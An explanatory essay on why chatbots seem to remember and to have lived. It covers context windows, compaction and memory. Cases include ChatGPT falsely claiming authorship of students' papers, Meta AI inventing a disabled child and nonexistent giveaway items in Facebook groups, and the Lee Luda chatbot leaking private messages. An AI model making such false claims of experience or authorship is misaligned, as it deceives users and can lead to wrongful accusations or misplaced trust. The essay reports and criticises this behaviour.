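# Why chatbots seem to remember and to have lived: what their answers really draw on

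## What a chatbot draws on when it answers

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Two widely used ones are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text. Their replies can sound as though they came from someone with a past, because they refer to earlier remarks, mention other people who had the same trouble, and sometimes describe things the chatbot supposedly did. Some of these statements are based on text the model can read and others have no basis, but both kinds are worded the same way.

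A chatbot might tell someone who has been asking about bread, "As you said earlier, your kitchen is cold, so let the dough rise overnight. People often tell me their second loaf comes out better." The user mentioned the cold kitchen two messages earlier, and the model reads that message again as it writes. The advice about slow rising comes from training, presumably from cookery books and baking forums. The remark about second loaves may well be true, since many bakers have written the same thing, but the model has no record of anyone telling it so. "People often tell me" is therefore a false claim of experience, which is a statement that the model did, lived through or remembers something that never happened to it.

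### Weights and context

The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) describes in *Training is not the same as chatting* how developers set them in two phases. First, they spend months adjusting the weights to capture how words relate to each other, using terabytes of training data (Wikipedia, a large part of the web, books, newspapers, academic papers). The resulting model can complete sentences but is poor at conversation. Post-training then turns it into an assistant with a set manner. In one common method, people compare replies, and developers adjust the weights to favour the kind they prefer.

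A phrase like "people often tell me" could come from either phase. Doctors, shopkeepers and advice columnists write that way, and raters may well reward a warm conversational tone. A reader usually cannot tell from the reply which phase it came from. The weights hold patterns and some passages memorised word for word, but no record of where each pattern came from, so a model cannot trace the second-loaf remark to a forum post the way a person might recall who told them.

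Once training ends, the weights normally stay as they are. Willison quotes Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, who described an earlier version of Claude as a single static file, loaded on tens of thousands of identical servers and never changed after loading. A user's corrections therefore don't alter the file. Willison has heard from people who wasted weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to train a better bot. He finds the mistake understandable, since chatbots imitate people, people learn from what they hear, and computers are good at storing things.

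So anything particular to one conversation has to reach the model through the context window, which is all the text the model can read while it writes one reply, up to a fixed limit. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for developers, likens it to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training data. Developers measure it in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. The reply also counts towards the limit, because the model has to read what it has written so far to continue.

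The context window usually contains text before the user types anything. The developer puts a system prompt there, which gives the model its instructions and which the user usually can't see. In Anthropic's illustration of how a session begins in Claude Code, a programming assistant, the system prompt takes up 4,200 tokens, or about 3,000 words.

### Three turns, counted in tokens

A language model is stateless, which means it has nothing from earlier requests unless someone supplies it again. OpenAI's manual describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* also uses the word and tells programmers to send the full conversation history every time. (An API lets other software send requests to the model.) A chat app sends the history for the user.

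Suppose the bread conversation has a system prompt of 500 tokens. The user writes three messages, of 20, 15 and 10 tokens, and the first two replies are 200 and 150 tokens long.

| Turn | What the model reads | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt (500) and first message (20) | 520 |
| 2 | The same 520, the first reply (200) and the second message (15) | 735 |
| 3 | The same 735, the second reply (150) and the third message (10) | 895 |

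The user has typed 45 tokens, and the model has processed 2,150 to answer them, including the system prompt and the remark about the cold kitchen three times each. When the third reply begins "as you said earlier", the earlier words are among the 895 tokens the model is given for that reply, so it doesn't need any memory of the previous turns.

Real token counts follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. In Anthropic's documentation, a request containing the greeting "Hello, Claude" is 12 tokens long. The next request is 30 tokens long because it contains that greeting again, the reply "Hello!" and a new question.

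In *The Illusion of Continuity*, Steve Hargadon (2026) explains to general readers that the chat interface stores the messages and replays them to the model at each turn, so the continuity comes from outside the model. He calls the feeling of an ongoing exchange an illusion. His account of the mechanism seems right, but "illusion" seems a little strong, since the user really did mention the kitchen and a reply that repeats this is accurate.

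The research organisation Rethink Priorities offers another way to picture it, in an essay on why chatbots are hard to treat as persons. A conversation is a single script, with labels that mark which lines belong to the user and which to the assistant, and the model's whole job is to extend the script. Successive turns may even go to different machines, because companies spread requests over many identical servers. Rethink Priorities compares this to an agency of writers who are clones of one another, where whoever is free picks up the script and adds the next line. Nobody notices the change of writer, since everything the next one needs is on the page. (Whether anything in this arrangement persists that a user could be said to know is a further question.)

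The script is also the model's record of its own side of the conversation, and other people can write in it. Anthropic tells developers that the earlier assistant messages in a request need not come from Claude. A developer could insert a reply in which the assistant describes a week in Crete, and at the next turn the model would read it under the assistant's label, just like a reply it had produced. Claude models up to version 4.5 also let developers write the start of the model's next reply. In Anthropic's example, the user asks for the Latin for "ant" and offers three options, the developer supplies "The answer is (", and the model adds "C".

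Rethink Priorities argues that a model could tell which lines were its own only by comparing the words on the page with the words it would have rated as likely. The argument is based on how these networks work, and it doesn't show how well any given model can make that comparison.

A false claim of experience can influence a chatbot's later replies. If the second reply contains "people often tell me", the model receives that phrase on the third turn as part of the conversation so far. If the user then asks who these people were, the model has to continue a script in which the assistant has already claimed to hear from them. Rethink Priorities suggests that models treat the assistant's past lines as a guide to its future ones. The model may therefore add detail to an invented anecdote instead of retracting it.

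If the user then opens a new chat and types the 10-token question "How long should the dough rise in my kitchen?", the model receives 510 tokens, the system prompt and the question. It does not receive the 395 tokens exchanged by the third turn of the old chat, or the third reply. These probably still exist on the company's servers, and the user can scroll through them in the list of old chats. The model's weights have not changed, so it can answer general questions about bread as well as before, but it has no information about this kitchen. It may respond with a question about the kitchen or with something plausible about kitchens in general.

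### Stored chats and reused computation

Some providers can store a conversation between turns, but the model still doesn't remember it and has to read it again each time. OpenAI lets developers store a conversation on its servers under an identifier, or link a new request to the previous response, so that the developer sends only the newest message. Anthropic is testing something similar, in which a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. OpenAI still bills every earlier token in the chain as input, because the model reads it again. In the bread example, the developer would send 10 tokens at the third turn and the model would read 895.

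With caching, the server does keep something the model computed. As a network processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers for each token. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains how a server can store those numbers, for five minutes by default, and reuse them when the next request begins with exactly the same text. At the third turn of the bread conversation, it could reuse the work on the first 735 tokens and process only the 160 new ones. If a single word near the beginning has changed, the server must redo everything after it.

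The cache comes closer to a lingering state than anything else in the process, but according to Anthropic, the response is identical to what it would have been without caching. If the cache is erased, the next answer simply takes longer and costs more (on Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, a cached token costs a twentieth of the usual price). Cached text takes up as much of the context window as any other text, and different organisations never share a cache, even if their prompts are identical.

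### When a chat outgrows the window

A conversation of 895 tokens is tiny. The newest Claude models can read a million tokens at once, and Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates the older limit of 200,000 with about 500 pages. But long working sessions do reach such limits, especially when they involve large files. Software then has to reject the request, cut the conversation or summarise it.

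The crude option is for the chat interface to drop the oldest messages from the window as new ones arrive, a method Anthropic calls "first in, first out". In the bread chat, the message about the cold kitchen would be among the first to go. The user would still see it on the screen, and might reasonably wonder why the chatbot had started recommending a two-hour rise.

The usual remedy is now compaction, which means summarising the conversation. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes how the model writes a summary once the input passes a threshold, which is 150,000 tokens unless the developer changes it. Later requests leave out everything before the summary, and the model continues from there. The standard instruction states the aim as "to provide continuity" and warns the model that the raw history may no longer be accessible.

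While the software replaces the long text with a short one, users of the Claude app may see a notice that Claude is "organizing its thoughts." Anthropic says the app preserves the full chat so that Claude can refer to it later. Claude can therefore recover lost details in principle, but the whole chat does not go back into the context window.

In OpenAI's version, an encrypted item carries forward what the company calls "key prior state and reasoning". Users cannot read this item, so they cannot check what it left out. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, says that with its equivalent, the model continues "as if the full history were still there".

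A model that relies on a summary can misstate the earlier conversation. Every summary leaves things out, and whoever writes it has to guess what will matter later. A summary of the bread chat might record that the user wants an overnight rise but omit the reason. It might also turn "my kitchen is a bit cold in the mornings" into "user has a cold kitchen", and the model might then write "as you said earlier" before something the user never quite said. The user can check that remark against the original conversation, but the model has only the summary.

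A chatbot can also fail to use text that is still in its context window, so a model that contradicts message 40 at message 90 may well still have had message 40 available. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, an effect called context rot. Hargadon adds that models tend to give more weight to the beginning and end of the context than to the middle, and reports that in long sessions he regularly has to remind the chatbot of decisions they had already made. His own experience is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it is consistent with Anthropic's warning.

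### Text that nobody typed

The script can include more than the user's and assistant's messages. When a chatbot searches the web or opens a file, the results are added to its context window as text. Uploaded documents and images go there too. When there is too much material to load, software can use retrieval, which finds the passages that seem relevant and gives only those to the model. Claude's "projects", folders of files that a user attaches to a set of chats, work this way.

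Some of the added text can make a chatbot seem to perceive what is happening. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* mentions that Claude Code adds a notice to the conversation when a file changes, so a remark such as "I see you've edited the settings" may be based on one line from the software. After each tool call, several Claude models also receive a running count of the tokens they have used. If one of them says the conversation is getting long, it may be drawing on that count, which the user never typed and may never see. The newest Claude models do not receive this automatic count.

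Software also removes material that the model could previously see. Claude Code drops the oldest images once a session has too many. The model can still discuss a dropped screenshot, but only by relying on what it and the user wrote about it at the time. Anthropic also offers developers a feature that clears old tool results, such as the contents of a file the model opened much earlier.

Many current models write out some reasoning before they reply, and this reasoning takes up space in the context window like everything else. Recent Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns, while on older ones the API removes it before the next turn. If a user asks an older model why it recommended an overnight rise, the model can read its recommendation but not the reasoning that led to it. It can still give an explanation, which may be correct, but it composes that explanation when asked.

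### Three continuities

A user who reads "as you said earlier" may be assuming that the model still has the earlier messages from the same chat. In ordinary chat apps it does by default, because the app resends the conversation at every turn, until earlier messages are cut or summarised. A programmer who works with the model directly must resend the history or ask the provider to store it.

A model needs extra software to carry information from one of a person's chats to the next automatically. Willison advised in 2024 that every new chat starts from scratch, and that is still true of the model on its own. Many products now add a memory feature, which saves notes or past chats and supplies them to the model in later conversations. Users can also do this by hand. Hargadon recommends keeping a file of preferences and standing instructions and uploading it at the start of each chat. Both methods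 work by putting the text in the context window.

In the basic arrangement, a chatbot does not remember its conversations with other users, though a phrase like "people often tell me" implies that it does. Everyone who uses a given model shares its weights, but what one person types does not enter another person's context window or change the weights while they talk. A company may later use some of its customers' chats to train a new model, but this is slow. Willison thinks that many people, possibly including lawmakers, imagine a much faster process in which the machine memorises whatever anyone types and can repeat it to the next person who asks.

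## What a chatbot can know of other people's conversations

In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce acted on a similar belief. While grading the last three assignments of a class of graduating seniors, he pasted them into ChatGPT to find out whether it had written them. Kotaku's *Entire Class Of College Students Almost Failed Over False AI Accusations* reproduces the email in which he explained his method to the class. He checked each paper twice and gave it a zero if ChatGPT answered both times that it had written the paper. ChatGPT gave that answer for all of them, so everyone would get an "X" in the course, and anyone unhappy with that could write another assignment.

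Some of the students had already walked across the stage at graduation. One student's partner told Rolling Stone that seniors were temporarily going without their diplomas, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Professor Failed More Than Half His Class*. Several students sent the instructor Google Docs timestamps to show that they had done the work themselves. He replied in the grading software, "I don't grade AI bullshit," according to Digital Trends' *Professor flunks entire class based on ChatGPT's false claims*. The timestamps cleared at least one student, who received an apology.

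Texas A&M University-Commerce said that nobody failed the class or missed graduation over the matter, and that the "X" was a temporary grade meaning "incomplete". It had cleared several students by then, and several others had chosen to write a new assignment. One student admitted using ChatGPT in the course, though a university representative told Kotaku that this was not for the final assignment.

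Even with that admission, the method doesn't work. ChatGPT gave the same answer about every paper, so its answers could not show which students had used it.

### Why ChatGPT said yes

When ChatGPT answered, its context window held its instructions, a student's paper and a question. If any of the students had used ChatGPT, OpenAI may well have had the transcripts on its servers, but a model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, and nothing connected it to those files. It could base its answer only on the paper's wording.

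Reddit users soon tried the same check on the instructor's own writing, according to Rolling Stone. One pasted in part of the abstract of his doctoral dissertation on pig farming, and ChatGPT replied that the passage "could indeed have been generated by a language model like ChatGPT". That is true of almost any competent paragraph, so it doesn't establish who wrote this one. When given the email accusing the class, ChatGPT replied, "Yes, I wrote the content you've shared." It added that if someone had used it to draft an email, it "wouldn't have a record of it". The second statement is correct, and without such a record ChatGPT had no basis for the first.

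The wording of the question probably played a part. "Did you write this?" suggests only one possible author, and post-training tends to favour replies that go along with the user. But leading questions can't be the whole explanation, because Burger, Talley and Trotter (2025) got a similar result with a neutral question in *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* In May and June 2025 they gave three chatbots 25 texts that people had written before 2020 (from textbooks, research papers and classroom materials) and asked whether each was AI-generated or human-written. ChatGPT, running GPT-4 Turbo, called 22 of the 25 AI-generated, each time with a stated confidence of 85% or higher. Claude 4 Sonnet got 7 wrong and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 8.

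Twenty-five texts is a small sample, and orderly explanations of computing are typical of chatbots. Student coursework is somewhat similar, though, and a language model often misjudged it in a larger test. For *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*, Leinonen and Denny (2026) took 854 short answers by first-year engineering students in Auckland and had GPT-4o write 100 answers to the same question. They then asked a language model, ten times per answer, whether a language model had written it. The model classified students' answers as machine-written in 66.7% of checks and GPT-4o's answers as machine-written in 30.4%. When the researchers told GPT-4o to write like a student, the figure for its answers fell to 3.4%.

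The check did better on longer reflective pieces, where it flagged 63.8% of GPT-4o's default texts. But it also flagged 16.8% of the students' texts, which would mean about five accusations in a class of 30.

### What would have answered the question

OpenAI could have searched its own logs for the students' sentences. Commenters at Slashdot quickly recognized this, but also saw that anyone could use such a search to pry into other people's chats. One suggested that the search reveal only whether ChatGPT had ever produced a passage, not who received it. That would not protect students whose coursework was checked, because the instructor already knows whose paper it is. A log search would also miss text from another company's chatbot, and probably any text the student had thoroughly reworded.

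A watermark would make it possible to identify a model's text without the logs. As the model writes, software slightly favours certain tokens according to a secret rule. A reader wouldn't notice, but someone who has the rule can count those tokens and check whether there are more than chance would produce. Burger and colleagues point out that the pattern has to be added while the model is writing, so the method can't identify text from a model that doesn't add one. Leinonen and Denny add that watermarks are not widely accessible and are very fragile in some settings, including code.

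The remaining possibility is that a model can recognise its own style, as a columnist might recognise an unsigned piece as her own without remembering writing it. The model would need no record of anyone's chats to do this, and it is probably the closest to what the instructor thought he was getting.

### Can a model recognise its own writing?

Evidence from 2024 was mixed on whether language models can recognize their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4, without special training, could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy (reported in Barkhordar and Thapa's *Style, Not Self*, 2026). But in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Davidson, Surkov and colleagues tested whether ten leading models could pick out their own answers to "security questions" that the models had written, and found no consistent ability to do so. The models seemed to choose the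 answer they rated best, regardless of who had written it.

Another experiment from that year suggests where such an ability might come from. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, compared a small chat model from Meta with the same model before post-training. The chat model could tell its own text from a person's, while the earlier version could barely do so, if at all. Both used length as a clue, but the earlier version wrongly expected its own texts to be shorter, while the chat model correctly expected them to be longer. Post-training had apparently taught the chat model a fact about how it writes, which is very different from remembering having written something.

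More recent work is mostly discouraging. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write 100 texts each at two lengths, then asked every model about every text. One version of the test used the Texas question, a yes-or-no "Did you write this?" Since each model had written only a tenth of the texts, one that always said no would have scored 90%. The models averaged 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500. One model scored 11.4% on the longer texts, close to the 10% it would have scored by always saying yes.

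GPT-5, Grok 4 and two other models almost never identified a text as their own, while GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, did so for nearly half. So what happens to a class could depend on which chatbot its instructor used.

When the researchers gave the models a list of all ten candidates and asked which had written each text, accuracy was between 10% and 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning suggests that they associated good prose with famous names. GPT-5 once ruled itself out by writing, "OpenAI's gpt-5 isn't released yet, so that's not real." The mistake is understandable, because its training data come from before its release.

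Barkhordar and Thapa ran similar tests on computer code in 2026. They showed each of five models one solution at a time and asked whether the model had written it. A third of the solutions were the model's own. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on a model's own work with the success rate on everyone else's, so a model that always answers yes or always answers no gets 50%. Across three sets of programming problems, the scores ranged from 49% to 58%.

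The models appeared to do much better, or much worse, when they saw two solutions side by side and had to pick out their own. The table lists some of the pairings.

| Model choosing | Author of the other solution | How often its own was longer | How often it chose its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 81.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 53% | 50.0% |
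| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 6% | 30.5% |

The fourth row makes it hard to believe that Claude Haiku can recognise its own code, although the second row alone would suggest it can. Most of the models seem to have picked the longer, better documented solution as their own, which is right only when the model writes the wordier code. In the GPT-5 and Grok pairing, always choosing the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time, well above GPT-5's own score. When the researchers removed comments and standardised variable names, ten of the twelve results they rechecked fell to about chance.

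A classifier they trained could still tell most of the stripped solutions apart, so code does carry marks of its author that the chatbots were failing to use. In principle, then, a purpose-built detector should work better than asking a chatbot. But staff at Temple University tested one from the plagiarism service Turnitin in the summer of 2023 and told Fortune (2023) that it was "incredibly inaccurate". It was best at confirming human work and worst with text that mixed human and AI writing.

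*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to explain the conflicting results. It tested up to 21 models on four kinds of writing, asking them which of two texts was their own and, separately, which was better. Depending on the kind of writing, a model's tendency to prefer its own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often it recognised that text. Models did well against weaker rivals but scored below chance against stronger ones, more often picking the rival's text as their own.

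The models do seem to have some real ability. The researchers estimated that, against rivals of equal strength, 21 of 23 would score above chance in the two-text test. Small models also improved with training.

Accuracy was also generally lower when the researchers placed a text in the script as one of the assistant's own earlier messages than when they pasted it into the user's message. When they placed a single text as an assistant message, the estimated accuracies for evenly matched models were all within five percentage points of guessing. Rethink Priorities had argued that a model can identify its own lines only by the probability it assigns to the words, and these results are some evidence that models are not very good at doing so.

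Most of these experiments compared text from different models, and telling a chatbot's writing from a student's may be easier. But the instructor used the weaker format, a yes-or-no question about a single text. Even if ChatGPT could recognize its own writing, he would have learned only that a paper read like ChatGPT's work.

### Lee Luda

Unlike ChatGPT, which claimed to have written papers in chats it could not see, the software behind the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda did have access to other people's private messages, and it sent them out as Luda's own words.

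Scatter Lab launched the chatbot Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It soon had more than 750,000 users. The company already ran an app called Science of Love. Customers gave the app their chats with a partner or love interest on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, and paid for an estimate of the other person's affection. Scatter Lab used those chats to build Luda.

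Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that Scatter Lab trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion of the messages, from some 600,000 people. The company also put about 100 million of the messages, written by women in their twenties, into a response database. When a user wrote to Luda, the software selected one of those stored messages and sent it as the reply.

Luda's statements about herself could therefore be false of her but true of someone else. If she told a user that she had quarrelled with her sister over a borrowed coat, the claim would be false, because Luda had no sister, but quite possibly some woman had had such a quarrel and told her boyfriend about it on KakaoTalk. Many of Luda's anecdotes came from one person in this way, whereas a model like ChatGPT builds its sentences token by token, and an anecdote it produces usually doesn't come from any one person.

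Within weeks, users reported that Luda was giving out personal details. *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues (Comprehensive)* (Bu) mentions real names and detailed addresses ("Iruda" is another spelling of "Luda"). *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim, 2021) adds bank account numbers. Some people said that when they gave Luda an ex-lover's pet name for them, the chatbot replied in a similar tone. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot drawing on 100 million messages from young women would probably remind many people of somebody.

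Scatter Lab replied that it had removed names, phone numbers, addresses, digits and English text from the data. Its chief executive later told Chea (*Lee Lu-da 2.0*, 2021) that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were either manipulated or "mosaics". That may be true of many of them, but a filter for digits and English letters would not catch a Korean name in Korean script, and the company conceded that it had missed some personal information.

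Scatter Lab suspended Luda on January 12, 2021. By then the chatbot was also notorious for abusive remarks about lesbians, disabled people and others. Three days later the company announced that it would discard the database and the model, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

On April 28, South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900) on Scatter Lab for eight violations. It found that the company had trained the model without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses, which had been in dispute. Scatter Lab had relied on a line in its terms about "new service development", but the regulator ruled that people logging in to a dating app could not have foreseen that a chatbot would use their messages.

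Other violations had less to do with Luda's replies. According to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, Scatter Lab collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent, handled information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and failed to destroy the data of members who had left. The company had also posted 1,431 of the messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, with 22 first names and 34 locations still in them.

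Some of the people whose messages the company had used also sued it. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded them up to 400,000 won each, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the ruling as under appeal.

Luda returned in 2022 in a new version that generates its sentences. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* reports that it blocks any sentence that a person wrote. The chief executive had given the example that Luda, having learned from someone's message "I'm still doing this", would write "I'm working hard" instead.

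### What can pass from one user to another now

Today's large chatbots also generate their sentences, and they have no database of strangers' messages to choose from. Information can still get from one user to another in a few ways.

Other people's conversations can reach a chatbot slowly, through training. As of late 2025, OpenAI trained on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switched this off. Anthropic had begun asking people with personal Claude accounts to choose whether it could train on theirs, and Google used some Gemini conversations but offered a setting to prevent it. By default, all three companies generally did not train on business customers' data. A chat used in training is one of a huge number of texts, and it usually makes only a slight change in how a later model handles some kind of question.

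Models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data word for word because they have memorised them. Researchers have found that larger models memorise more, and that models are much more likely to reproduce a passage that appeared many times in the data. A famous speech or a standard software licence is therefore far more likely to be reproduced than something one person typed once. To reduce the risk, developers remove duplicates and try to filter out personal details, but a detail that appears only a few times can occasionally get through.

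Even if a model repeated a real address from somebody's chat, it could not identify the address as a leak, because it has no record of its sources. The address would look just like one it had made up, and the person reading it couldn't tell the difference without checking whether anyone lives there.

Ordinary software faults can expose other people's conversations faster, without involving the model's knowledge. In March 2023, a bug in open-source software used by ChatGPT mixed up account data stored in a cache (not the kind that reuses a model's computations). Some users saw the titles of strangers' chats in their sidebar. Telangana Today's *South Korea* (2023) reports that for nine hours, some subscribers' payment details were also visible to others, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of credit cards.

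The fault affected 687 people in South Korea, and the regulator that had penalised Scatter Lab fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about $2,800. According to the Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*, the fine was for breaking the rules on reporting the breach, and the regulator found it hard to call the company's protective measures negligent. ChatGPT could not have helped a user who asked about those strange titles, because they appeared on the screen but not in its context window.

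### "Many users ask me this"

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why their bread came out dense, and the reply begins, "Many users ask me this." Many people probably do ask, and many may have asked this very model, since popular chatbots have so many users that several may have typed the same question that morning. But those conversations were in other context windows, so even if the sentence is true, the model did not write it because of them.

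Like the remark about second loaves, the phrase more likely comes from training. If the company trained the model on earlier users' chats, real questions to an earlier version of the chatbot may have helped make the phrase likely, which would give it some connection with real users. The model has no way to find this out, because training on forum posts or chats doesn't leave it with a count of how often anyone asked. It could write the same sentence in reply to a question nobody had asked before.

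A developer can give a chatbot information about other people's conversations. A flour company might write in its chatbot's system prompt that dense bread was the most common query last month, or connect the chatbot to a tool that counts questions in the support log. "Many users ask me this" would then be based on information supplied to the model, and would be as reliable as the company's figures. The customer couldn't tell this from the wording, since a chatbot without the figures can say the same thing. Asking "How many?" might help if the company can confirm the number, but a model without any such record may also produce one.

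## Meta's assistant says it has a child

In April 2024, Meta's assistant told a group of parents in New York that it had a child at school there. This could not be true, unlike a chatbot's claim that "many users ask me this," which could be.

A parent posted in a private Facebook group with tens of thousands of members, asking whether anyone had experience with a "2e" child in the city's gifted and talented programmes. "2e" is short for "twice exceptional" and describes a child who is academically gifted and has a disability. 404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* (2024) reproduces the top-ranked comment, which came from Meta AI and began, "I have a child who is also 2e." Meta AI said the child had been in a citywide programme at The Anderson School, where the teachers were supportive and the curriculum was challenging. It also said it had heard mixed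 reviews of the programmes in District 3, and advised the parent to visit the schools.

"What in the Black Mirror is this?!" the parent replied. The assistant answered that it was just an AI and had no sinister intentions like those in the show. Later in the exchange it wrote, "I'm just a large language model, I don't have personal experiences or children." Other members said they could keep this up forever, because the bot would never stop responding. The posts disappeared shortly before 404 Media published its story.

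It seems nobody had asked the assistant to reply. According to Facebook's help pages, in groups with the feature switched on, Meta AI would respond if someone tagged it or if a member's question went an hour without a reply. Administrators could turn the feature off. Under the one-hour rule, the assistant replied to questions that members had left unanswered, and some of those must have required experience that few people had.

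The same rule seems to have produced a second case near Boston, in a forum where people give away unwanted things. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, exactly one hour after a user posted a request for certain items, the assistant offered a "gently used" Canon camera and a nearly new portable air conditioner that it claimed never to have needed, though neither item existed.

Meta responded that the technology was new and might not always give the intended response. Its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, told the Associated Press that the assistant was loosening up, since some people had found the previous model "a little stiff and sanctimonious". The Associated Press connected this with the invented lives. That may be right, but it isn't clear which model wrote the comment, because the parents' exchange came before Meta announced its new models.

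### What the model knew about the school

Some of the comment was usable. The table separates its main statements by what the model could have based them on.

| Statement in the comment | Possible basis |
|---|---|
| The Anderson School has a citywide gifted programme | Training data; the statement is true |
| District 3 programmes get mixed reviews | Perhaps parents' posts in the training data, but the model could not say which |
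| The teachers supported my child's needs | None, because there was no child |
| Visit the schools before choosing | Common advice, sensible whoever gives it |

In the bread conversation, deleting "people often tell me" would have left the advice about second loaves intact. But the child's experience was the only evidence offered for the remark about the teachers, so without the child, a reader has no reason to believe that the school is good with 2e children. The school may be good with them, and the model may have picked up real parents' praise of it, but such comments tend to praise teachers anyway.

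The parent had asked for experience, good or bad, and only the invented part of the comment met that request. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado Boulder, writes in Discover Magazine that people ask a group instead of a search engine because they want to hear from someone who has lived through the same thing, or because they want sympathy. She has type 1 diabetes and follows groups in which parents of newly diagnosed children ask for help. She writes that a chatbot claiming to have raised a diabetic child would be "borderline cruel" there.

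### Why the answer came in the first person

Fiesler nevertheless thinks the comment makes complete sense as the output of a language model, which works more like autocomplete than a search engine. When someone asks a support group "does anyone here have experience with this?", most of the people who reply have some. So in the training data, text like "my son" or "we went through this" usually follows such a question, and a model trained to predict text will rate those words as likely.

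After the model has written "I have a child", the rest of the comment has to fit that claim. A parent in this thread would probably name a school and then probably mention its teachers. Each token is plausible given the ones before it, but nothing in the process checks whether the writer has a child. In a group for giving things away, the same process produces an offer of a camera that the model doesn't have.

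Post-training is supposed to prevent this by making replies such as "I don't have children" more likely than the forum pattern, and in ordinary chats it largely does. It may have failed here because a thread among parents looked too little like those chats, but this is a guess that depends on instructions in the assistant's context window, which outsiders haven't seen. The retraction is consistent with the guess. When the parent challenged the assistant, the thread became more like a conversation between a user and a chatbot, and the model produced the kind of sentence that post-training favours, which it evidently could have produced an hour earlier.

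In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) studied how much of the text that chatbots learn from would be false if a machine wrote it. They took about 100 short exchanges from each of nine sources, most of them collections that developers use to train chatbots. They asked people recruited online to imagine that a machine had given the second line of each exchange, and to rate whether the machine could truthfully say it. Some participants imagined a friendly humanoid robot and others a chatbot from 2027. After discarding careless responses, the researchers had ratings of 880 exchanges from 286 people.

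Participants judged about 20% of the lines from Reddit impossible for a machine. The figure was about 30% for small talk between paid workers who were getting to know each other, and about half for single sentences from the personas that such workers act out. They judged nearly every line from a collection of restaurant bookings and similar tasks possible. Giving the machine a humanoid body raised the ratings only slightly.

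These judgements are noisy. Each exchange had only four or five raters, and more than a third of the explanations participants gave for low or middling ratings were unclear. But the differences between sources are large and match what the sources contain. One persona in the collection includes the line "My father used to work for Ford," and a model trained on such material learns to say that it has a father.

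The researchers also tested Blender, a Meta chatbot trained on a similar mixture, and participants judged about a third of its lines impossible. Fortune (2022) reported that a successor, BlenderBot 3, told people in August 2022 that it was Christian and a plumber. It could well have got both claims from acted personas.

Telling a model in its prompt that it is an AI can reduce such claims, but doesn't always prevent them. Gros and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, instructions that described it as an AI assistant. They then gave it 40 remarks that had previously been chosen because replies to them were rated poorly. About 17% of the largest version's answers still claimed things impossible for a machine, with an uncertainty range of roughly 8% to 25%. Models around a hundredth of its size did about as well.

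An earlier and more famous case involved Google's LaMDA. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had come to regard the model as a person, published conversations with it. LaMDA spoke of the pleasure of "spending time with friends and family in happy and uplifting company". *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) places this line alongside the Meta comment. Lemoine told LaMDA that it often described things it had never done, such as being in a classroom, and asked whether it realised that it was making up stories. LaMDA replied that it was trying to empathise.

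That reply is a self-report LaMDA composed when he asked, so it is weak evidence of why LaMDA had mentioned a classroom. But people do often console a friend with a similar story of their own, and chatbots have learned to do the same. DeVrio and colleagues quote Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, which told a user who had just been refused by a woman that someone had refused it today too. Google's Bard told a Reddit user who was used to cheaper incense, "I used to be the same way."

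### Playing a character

If a person without children wrote that comment, readers would call it a lie. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, instead describes a chatbot as playing a character. The model can produce a great many characters, and the text so far narrows down which of them might be speaking, but never to just one.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits the answers it has already given, and if the user has it regenerate that reply, it may name a different one. The assistant presumably hadn't settled on a child before writing the Facebook comment either. If someone had run it again on the same post,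 it might have named another school or not claimed to have a child.

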